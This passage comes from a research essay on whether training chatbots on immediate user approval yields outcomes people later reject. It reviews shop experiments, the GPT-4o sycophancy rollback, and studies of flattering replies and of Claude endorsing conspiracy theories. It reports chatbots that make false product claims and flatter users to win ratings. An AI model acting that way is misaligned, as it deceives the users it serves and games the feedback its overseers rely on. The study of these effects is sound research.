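In the calf example, let *p* be the chance of a clot and *L* the harm of missing one, where a needless visit to the doctor counts as 1. Suppose a rater picks A when *pL* is less than 1. One rater thinks a missed clot is 50 times as bad as a needless visit and puts the chance of a clot at one in a thousand. Her *pL* is 0.05, so she picks A. If the true chance is one in ten, her *pL* becomes 5 and her corrected vote goes to B. A second rater thinks a missed clot is only five times as bad as a needless visit. Her *pL* at the true chance is 0.5, so she still picks A. The designers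 may find the second rater's weighting strange, but this rule requires them to keep her vote.

Correcting facts is the best available answer to Infante and colleagues, who accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, for example, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and we can explain this without assuming an inner rational agent. Correcting facts also keeps the designers' claim about raters modest enough to avoid most of Berlin's complaint. But someone still has to select the facts, and the two pages on clots produced opposite majorities even though both were accurate.

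Designers could also list several defensible sets of conditions in advance and publish the result under each. In the calf case the figures might look like this:

| Question | Immediate votes | After the page on the danger of clots | After the page that adds the cost of needless worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the reply mention a possible clot? | 70% yes | 95% yes | 92% yes |
| Is answer B better than answer A? | 30% yes | 80% yes | 40% yes |

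Critics have little to object to in the top row, because a majority says yes whichever column the designers use. In the bottom row, the choice of column decides the outcome, and anyone who reads the table can see that. Publishing every result would also stop a designer from presenting the best of ten results as the only one, and would answer Berlin's complaint about false reports. It wouldn't answer Enoch, who would ask why any column but the first should count.

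Bernheim and Rangel's method likewise relies on preferences that stay the same under different conditions. Infante and colleagues point out that the planner decides which conditions are irrelevant. Because the method often leaves options unranked, Bernheim and Rangel also suggest discarding choices people made when something impaired their attention or reasoning, but someone also has to judge when that happened. Where the table's columns disagree, the developer still has to choose which one to train on, and the table doesn't determine that choice.

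### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to judge

AI companies already ask their models to estimate what users want beyond what they request, and the models do so. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model to consider a user's immediate desires, her final goals, and standards she might not mention even if asked about her goals. For example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Joe Carlsmith, who doubted that any way of idealizing has special authority, is one of the document's two lead authors.

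Claude should also consider a user's "long-term flourishing", not only what serves her right now. This goes further than guessing what she would want, because what makes her flourish may differ from what she would endorse on reflection, and estimating it depends more heavily on someone's view of a good life. Claude makes the estimate during the conversation, following a document that Anthropic wrote and treats as the final authority on its vision for Claude.

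Askell and colleagues do limit what Claude may do with its estimate. They tell it to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and to care for her without being paternalistic or dishonest. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then fix it her way. In the calf example, this suggests Claude should tell the user about clots and let her decide whether to see a doctor. Here Askell and colleagues also avoid Berlin's impersonation, because they present flourishing as something Claude should care about on the user's behalf and don't claim that she has already chosen it.

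OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version, as quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), let the model politely push back against a request that "runs counter to the user's best interests". This too concerns what is good for the user, which the model has to judge on the spot. The 2025 wording may no longer apply, because OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update in August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes one from October with clearer guidance on human intent and personalization.

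OpenAI has also given its own version of the substitution objection in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains why the company doesn't want models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It instead wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. That gives users more say, but OpenAI still writes the Model Spec.

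Taking the users' side can also cause problems. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra training signal for a GPT-4o update it later withdrew, and that by OpenAI's account this helped make the model more sycophantic. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so in withdrawing the update OpenAI put its written standard ahead of what those votes had rewarded. In Coyne's terms this was extension, and there is little to object to as long as the company presents the standard as its own.

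Users can check some of these estimates better than others. Someone who asked for one bug fix will notice if the model rewrites her whole program, and can object in her next message. She is much less likely to notice a wrong guess about her long-term flourishing, because she sees only an answer that is slightly more cautious or less warm than it would otherwise have been.

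## Does training on immediate approval produce results that people later reject?

People often approve of a bad answer when they can't tell that it's bad, as the user with the swollen calf might on the evening she reads answer A. A developer who trains on such approval may get a model that is good at making users feel relieved. Researchers have tested for this effect in simulated shops and looked for signs of it in real conversations.

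### Why false hope can raise a rating

People usually ask for advice because they want something to go well afterwards. If they rate the advice straight away, the rating is partly a prediction, and the advice itself can change what they predict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the value a user expects from the value she is likely to get:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

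Here *s* is a possible state of the world and *z* is what the user has in mind after the conversation. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is how well things will go for her on average if *s* is the true state and she acts on *z*. The foresight value averages *EU* over *b*, her own beliefs about the world, while the hindsight value averages it over *P*, the beliefs of a simulator that has not read the conversation. A misleading answer can therefore change *b* but not *P*.

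Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she leaves without buying, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it tells her that option C has 8K and she is 90 percent sure this is right, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. Training on her immediate rating would therefore favour the false answer. This can happen without the chatbot planning to deceive her, because training makes highly rated answers more likely.

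The simulator can also be wrong, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making those mistakes worse. A simulator that was always too optimistic would still reward some bad advice.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a long enough simulation brings a rater's choices as close as one likes to those she would make after seeing every consequence. If the simulation stops after *N* steps, it can misstate the difference between two courses of action by at most

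$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *γ* is the weight each step gets relative to the one before it, and *r* is the reward at a single step. With *γ* = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the possible error is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The guarantee assumes that the simulation is accurate, and it is weak for short simulations. One that stopped on the evening the user read answer A would miss any harm from a clot that came later.

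### Training a shop assistant on simulated outcomes

The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and in the shopping test it worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer tells the chatbot which feature she needs and asks about three products.
2. She buys one of them or leaves.
3. An AI model simulates the result, such as whether the television she bought has 8K resolution.
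4. A judge compares this conversation and its result with those from a second shop, and picks the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on the judge's choices, either through a reward model or with direct preference optimization.

The comparison method, ordinary RLHF, leaves out the third step. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features but the customer could not, so she depended on what it told her. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. An AI judge, Llama-3.1-70B, made all the choices and also simulated the results. The "immediate approval" in this experiment was therefore one model's estimate of what would satisfy a customer.

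They scored the customers' results with a measure called "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The designers chose this standard, and it gives a lower score to a customer who happily pays more for something she likes.

Training a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate feedback through a reward model brought simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their utility averaged −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71 percent of the customers must have bought the wrong thing. Training on simulated hindsight instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model itself was the simulator. In tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice with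 a different small model, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, a chatbot's accuracy was 44 percent before it was trained on shop conversations alone. It was 43 percent after training with immediate feedback and 50 percent after training with hindsight feedback.

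### What 200 people said before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

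| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the clearest evidence that people can later reject the results of training on immediate approval. The immediate ratings in the first row are nearly tied, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The returns and the ratings given after the outcome also don't depend on how the researchers defined utility.

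The tie fits the theory a little poorly, because the first chatbot had learned to please an AI judge but pleased real people no more than the second did. To check how well the judge predicted people's views, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the judge agreed with the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of agreeing in all ten.

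Hindsight was also easy to use in this setting because participants learned within minutes whether a television had 8K resolution. The calf example is harder because most users who receive answer A have only a strain. A judge who saw one simulated outcome at a time would therefore usually prefer A, even if B had the higher hindsight value on average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

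Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts and launched the update.

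OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the company could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

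The episode shows that users can approve of a model that its developer withdraws within days. It is weaker evidence that those users changed their minds, because OpenAI published no later ratings from the people who had liked the update in testing, and the complaints after launch may have come from different people. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and it says only that the clicks "likely" amplified the problem.

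The testers had spent a long time with the model, while a user who clicks thumbs-up is judging a single reply. One flattering reply may seem kind, and the fault may become obvious only after twenty of them. OpenAI followed the many quick judgments from users, which probably shared a bias, over the few considered ones from testers. It has since said it will block a launch over doubts like the testers', even when user tests look good.

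### Why people rate flattery highly

Experiments on flattering chatbots help explain the users' approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

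The people with the agreeable chatbot trusted it more, rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

The final version, published in *Science* (Cheng et al., 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The results were similar, and participants' views of the dispute did not differ significantly by whether the reply was warm or neutral, or by whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. The researchers also tested 11 existing models, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When the Reddit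 community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to agree with users. But participants gave ratings only right after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether they later rejected the flattery. Nobody checked who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, either. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, and for them the critical chatbot was the misleading one. The two chatbots were also opposites, so the gap between a flattering chatbot and a balanced one is probably smaller.

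A second rating a week later might not have been lower, because someone who leaves the conversation surer that she was right, and less inclined to apologize, is less likely to hear the other side of the story. The researchers told participants only after the survey that they had instructed the chatbot to agree. Another rating at that point would have shown whether participants still valued the agreement.

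### Regret in conversations with Claude, and its absence

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, without any researcher reading them. They were looking for what they call "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave a user with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really her own, or actions that conflicted with her values. Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 for each type.

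The researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

Among conversations in which the harm seemed to have actually happened, approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs. In about 50 cases from the main sample, for example, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

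The method partly guarantees this apparent shift from approval to rejection. The researchers could usually recognize these cases only because the user expressed regret in the conversation, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The researchers would mostly have missed people who sent a drafted message and were pleased with it. The study also compares different conversations rather than following the same person from approval to regret.

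Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They approved of their conversations more often than average, even after the harm seemed to have happened. In about 50 other cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and some lost money. Most kept believing the theories and expressed no regret.

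This is a serious problem for any plan to ask people again later. Hindsight helped the shoppers because someone told them that the television lacked 8K. A person who still believes the false claim will use it to judge the advice, so her later rating will contain the same error as her first. In Liang and colleagues' terms, her beliefs *b* still don't match the facts. If a user receives answer A and her leg gets better, she may keep recommending the chatbot for years without learning that a clot was possible. Kanwal and Tran's rule against increasing the factual errors behind someone's preferences addresses this danger, but someone other than the user has to check the facts.

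Sharma and colleagues say the high approval for potentially harmful conversations could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some people may want to be told what to do and still be glad of it years later, in which case their approval isn't a mistake. The sample can't show whether this is true, because it includes only users who chose to give a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them.

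### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

Biased clicks do harm only if training passes the bias on to the model. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking for confirmation of a doubtful claim, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They generated 32 replies to each and had another Claude model label the disempowering ones.

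They then used the reward model to pick the best of *N* replies. The larger *N* is, the more the reward model's scores affect the result. Suppose half of the replies to each prompt are disempowering. A reward model that always scored those replies below the others would pick one only when all *N* were disempowering, which happens about 6 percent of the time with four replies. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would pick a disempowering reply half the time, however large *N* was.

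Anthropic's reward model behaved much more like the second kind. Having it choose from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which a reward model learns users' taste for such replies and training then amplifies it. But this reward model would also do little to prevent disempowering replies if something else pushed the model toward them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, and the labels were noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect. Anthropic also trained the reward model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the test doesn't show what training on thumbs-up clicks alone would do.

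### What Twitter users wanted to see

Social media companies have been training on immediate behaviour for longer than chatbot developers have. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) studied the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting what a user would do, such as reply or linger for two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent ones from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

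Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger and left readers angrier. Selecting for engagement therefore did give people tweets they said they didn't want, but the effect was modest and limited to political tweets.

In chatbot training, by contrast, a rater who compares two answers is saying which she prefers, so her choice is closer to a response in Milli and colleagues' survey than to how long a Twitter user lingers on a post. But people answered the survey as they read, so those responses were immediate too. The study therefore shows a conflict between what people do and what they say they want, and offers only indirect evidence about whether they later reject what they first approved.

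When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, but the result is a reason for caution about replacing one signal with another, because people's stated wishes had a bias of their own.

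### Five days of advice without more regret

The best evidence on the other side comes from a September 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile of the user from a survey, and the control group's had no information about the user. Personal information might make it easier for a chatbot to please someone, so one might expect more regret in the first two groups.

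Average regret did not increase significantly. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.08 points higher with memory and 0.14 higher with the survey profile. The published standard errors give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.32 for the second figure, so a large increase is very unlikely but a small one is possible. People in all three groups also rated the chatbot as more useful and competent as the days went by. Those ratings should have fallen if approval of AI advice tended to wear off quickly.

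The result has limited bearing on immediate approval because the regret questions asked whether people were sorry to have shared information about themselves, not whether they regretted following the advice. The chatbots differed in what they knew about the user, and none had been trained to be more agreeable than the others. Akbulut and colleagues leave the combination of personalization and sycophancy to future work. Participants also answered the regret questions right after the fifth conversation, before most of the advice could have had much effect on a relationship.

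After five days, people in the control and memory groups also felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had at the start. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something other than the conversations may have caused the change. If the conversations did cause it, a developer who looked only at the rising usefulness scores would have missed it.

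### An experiment that would settle the question

The shoppers gave ratings before and after the outcome, but their chatbots were trained with an AI judge. Real users helped to train GPT-4o, but OpenAI published no later ratings from them. Anthropic's call for interviews and randomized trials is therefore reasonable, and the most useful trial would repeat the shop experiment with human raters and real decisions.

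A developer would train two copies of the same model, one on people's immediate choices between answers and the other on choices people made after seeing the consequences and an independent fact check. The developer would then randomly assign new users to one of the two models for advice on real decisions with modest stakes, such as which laptop to buy or how to word a complaint to a landlord. Users would rate the advice immediately and again two weeks later. Before the second rating, half of each model's users would receive an independent fact check of the advice.

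The result to look at is how much further ratings fall for the model trained on immediate approval:

$$D=(\text{later}-\text{immediate})_{\text{approval-trained}}-(\text{later}-\text{immediate})_{\text{hindsight-trained}}$$

Subtracting the second change removes shifts that affect both models equally, including any caused by answering the same question twice. In the shop experiment, *D* was (2.65 − 3.74) − (3.71 − 3.69) = −1.11 points. Real advice would probably produce a smaller gap. If the changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the trial would need about 300 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 points. Researchers would have to invite more, since some people wouldn't return.

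If *D* were close to zero with and without the fact check, training on immediate approval would be safer than its critics think, at least for decisions like these. A clearly negative *D* in both halves would mean that people discover the problem themselves, and developers could correct for it by sending a follow-up question. The Claude conversations suggest that for some kinds of advice *D* might be negative only among users who received the fact check. Developers would then need to fact-check the advice as well as wait to follow up.

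## Are later judgments better, or only different?

A user who rates the same advice lower after two weeks may have learned that it was wrong, but she may also be in a worse mood or may never have had a firm opinion of it. A developer who pays for considered judgments is assuming that people mostly change their minds for good reasons. One way to check is to ask the same question again when nothing relevant has changed and see how often people still change their answers.

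### Asking about the same patients again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each description listed eight features, such as the years of life the patient would gain and how much the patient used to drink. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, judging 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize the repeated pairs.

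On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less consistent when the choice involved several trade-offs.

Even 20 percent is a lot. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from her usual answer only 34 to 38 percent of the time, because whichever patient she picked more often counts as usual. If a person gives her less usual answer one time in five, two of her answers picked at random will differ about a third of the time, which is close to the 32 percent of choices that people reversed in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment.

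Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had already run a smaller version with up to ten sessions, described in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair, and 86 to 88 percent of the time when opinion was divided. Of the 52 people, 47 changed an answer at least once.

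Carelessness doesn't explain this very well. People were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials, so slips of the mouse were probably rare. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair).

Close calls explain the inconsistency better. Both teams used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, and from those weights calculated the gap between her scores for the two patients. People were least consistent when the gap was small, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Under that formula, a person has a 95 percent chance of choosing the patient she scores higher when the gap is 3, but only a 62 percent chance when it is 0.5. A reversal on a close call is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the rater has learned anything.

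### When people change how they decide

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in people's decision rules. For each person, they fitted one model to the 60 answers from one session and another to the answers from a later session, then measured how often the two models predicted the same choice of patient. The predictions matched less often when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

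Sixty answers are too few to fit a model precisely, so models of the same person from different sessions will disagree somewhat. Boerstler and colleagues measured how much by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models from different sessions agreed 88 to 90 percent of the time for these simulated participants and 80 to 85 percent of the time for real people. By that comparison, more than half of the apparent change would have shown up even if nobody had changed.

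Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on both measures, so "unstable" here only means less stable than most.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with fairly simple rules and came to rely on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more complicated rules and also simplified them |
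| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but kept changing their importance |

The changes among the 153 people in the bottom row look the most random. These people decided faster than the 55 above them, and a model trained on their own choices had an error rate on new pairs 16 percentage points higher than one trained on the choices of the most stable group.

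The people who simplified are harder to interpret. Someone who starts by weighing eight features and ends up looking mainly at years of life gained may have worked out what matters most to her, or she may be tired of reading about kidney patients by then. Her later answers will be more consistent either way, and the researchers concede that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Rating AI answers again two days later

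The kidney experiments gave people nothing new to learn between sessions. In the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, participants had usually had time to use or check the AI's answer before they rated it again. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the first rating and the second. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. Ratings of accuracy, clarity and relevance also fell more often than they rose.

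Only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), in a study of eight people. Five independent tests have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 by luck.

The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and one of them pointed out that it no longer applied. She confirmed this and revised her rating, and the new rating was clearly an improvement. Another participant read several papers and raised his rating.

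A third said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the model agreed with her. She may have been right, but the study itself prompted the change in her judgment. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. To separate them, they would have needed an outside check of the answers and a comparison group that rated the answers again without having used them.

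### Arguing with people about their choices

Economists have tested this more directly by showing people that their choices conflict and seeing what they do. Leonard Savage changed his mind about Maurice Allais's gambles once he saw that he had broken his own axioms. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen, either Savage's case for the axiom or Allais's case for breaking it, and then let them choose again. The most common response was still to break the axiom.

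The sample was tiny and the money was imaginary, but a later repeat with 147 people and real payments gave a similar result. Of the 60 people who had broken the axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. The total number who broke it went from 60 to 61. If the experimenters had printed only Savage's argument, they could have reported that reflection leads people to accept his axiom.

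*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this approach with having people first endorse a general rule and then see where their own choices break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried that in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students. They offered six standard rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you take A over C". About 85 percent wanted each rule to choose for them, yet they broke the rules about as often as everyone else did.

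The researchers also offered a reversed version of each rule, under which the same person would have to take C over A. Only about one person in ten wanted these. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, of either kind, she could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. The researchers later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence, the rule that Allais's gambles test.

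| What people did about a conflict | Laboratory, standard rules | Laboratory, reversed rules | Online, independence | Online, independence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Did something else | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule usually changed the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck reasonably conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the person's own standards. But when the rule made no sense, people still changed their choices to fit it a fifth of the time, so some of the 47 percent probably reflects a general willingness to go along with rules.

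The online columns are more worrying for AI training, since many raters work online. Online participants who had endorsed a rule changed their choices to follow the senseless version exactly as often as the sensible one. When their choices conflicted with the sensible version, people with below-average scores on a short reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices (36 percent) as to drop the rule (17 percent). People with above-average scores were about as likely to drop the rule (30 percent) as to change their choices (27 percent). If changing one's choices were a sign of careful thought, we would expect the higher scorers to do it more often.

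### Learning or tidying up

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments. The same two investments appeared in several forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They did the same with some pairs of choices that already matched. Two to four weeks later, 237 students came back and repeated the whole procedure.

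Those students revised 46.0 percent of their conflicting choices to make them match, but changed only 1.9 percent of their matching ones. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent, although students had partly slipped back between the sessions. Conflicts involving options that were no longer open to the student did not become rarer, so some people may really want to choose that way.

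In 46 percent of their explanations for revising, students said they had made a mistake. In another 38 percent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both as learning, but in the second case the experiment may have created a preference instead of revealing one.

A student could also become consistent by picking one of her two answers more or less at random and sticking to it for the rest of the session, without getting any closer to what she wants. In that case, her final answers in the two sessions should agree no more often than her initial ones. But final answers agreed across sessions 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.1 percent for initial answers.

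This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that people learn something about their own preferences by reconsidering. The gain is small, though. Inconsistency fell by nearly two thirds, while disagreement between sessions fell by only about an eighth. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, which would account for some of the remaining disagreement, but even among those who saw the same sums, disagreement fell by only about a fifth.

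Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which each student has a fixed attitude to risk and makes random errors. They estimate that the variance of the errors fell by 70 percent, while average risk aversion did not clearly change. If reconsidering removes 70 percent of the error variance and changes nothing else, one reconsidered judgment is worth about 3.3 quick ones to a developer who averages many ratings. At 20 times the price, the developer would do better to buy more quick judgments.

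### When explaining a preference makes it worse

Developers often ask raters to give reasons because they assume this makes raters think harder. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Ratings from students who only tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Among students who wrote down why they liked or disliked the jams before rating them, the correlation was 0.11.

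A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues used students' own later satisfaction as the standard, which avoids the objection that students needn't share the experts' taste in jam. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a funny picture with a caption. Those who had to explain their tastes first were more likely to choose a funny one, and about three weeks later they were less happy with their posters than students who had chosen without explaining them.

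Wilson's explanation is that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preference to fit. It is easier to say why a captioned cat is funny than why one likes a Monet. Both experiments were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported a similar effect in basketball fans: those who analysed their reasons predicted real games less accurately. Their study supports the general idea, although it didn't repeat either original experiment.

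In the calf example, the comparison with jam probably applies to judging a reply's warmth but not to judging the chance of a clot. A rater who has to explain her choice may notice that answer A rules out a clot without evidence, a flaw that is easy to put into words. But if she has to explain why one gentle warning sounds kinder than another, she may talk herself into a preference she won't have next week.

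People also reward different qualities from the ones they say they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. The survey didn't ask about length, but among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, the largest increase for any feature measured.

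On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not put clearly more weight on the text features meant to capture it, but they did give higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. So their stated priorities were accurate about the overall impression they valued, such as "informative". Longer answers tended to give that impression, so a rater can correctly say she values informative answers and still reward padding.

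Specific requests were a better guide. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later on. A developer who wants to know whether a rater stands by her votes should therefore ask about particular features, such as whether she wants the longer of two equally accurate answers to win. Almost every rater would probably give a sincere yes if asked whether her votes reflect her values.

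### Four tests that can disagree

Researchers have judged changes of mind by whether the new judgments are more stable and fit the facts better, whether the person is more satisfied later, and whether she endorses the change. These tests can give opposite results.

Suppose a rater judges the calf example five times and chooses answer A each time. She then reads an accurate page about clots and judges the same example five more times. She now chooses B three times and A twice, because she is torn between the danger of a clot and the fright that B would cause. When asked which votes the developer should use, she picks the later ones.

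| Test | Votes it favours | How a worse judgment can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The first five, which were all A | A tired rater who follows one crude rule is very stable |
| Agreement with facts | The last five, since nobody could rule out a clot from the message | On questions of taste, there may be no fact to check |
| Later satisfaction | The first five, since most users had only a strain and were happy with A | People who never discover an error stay satisfied |
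| Her own endorsement | The last five, since she says she didn't know enough before | She may be deferring to the page or to the researcher |

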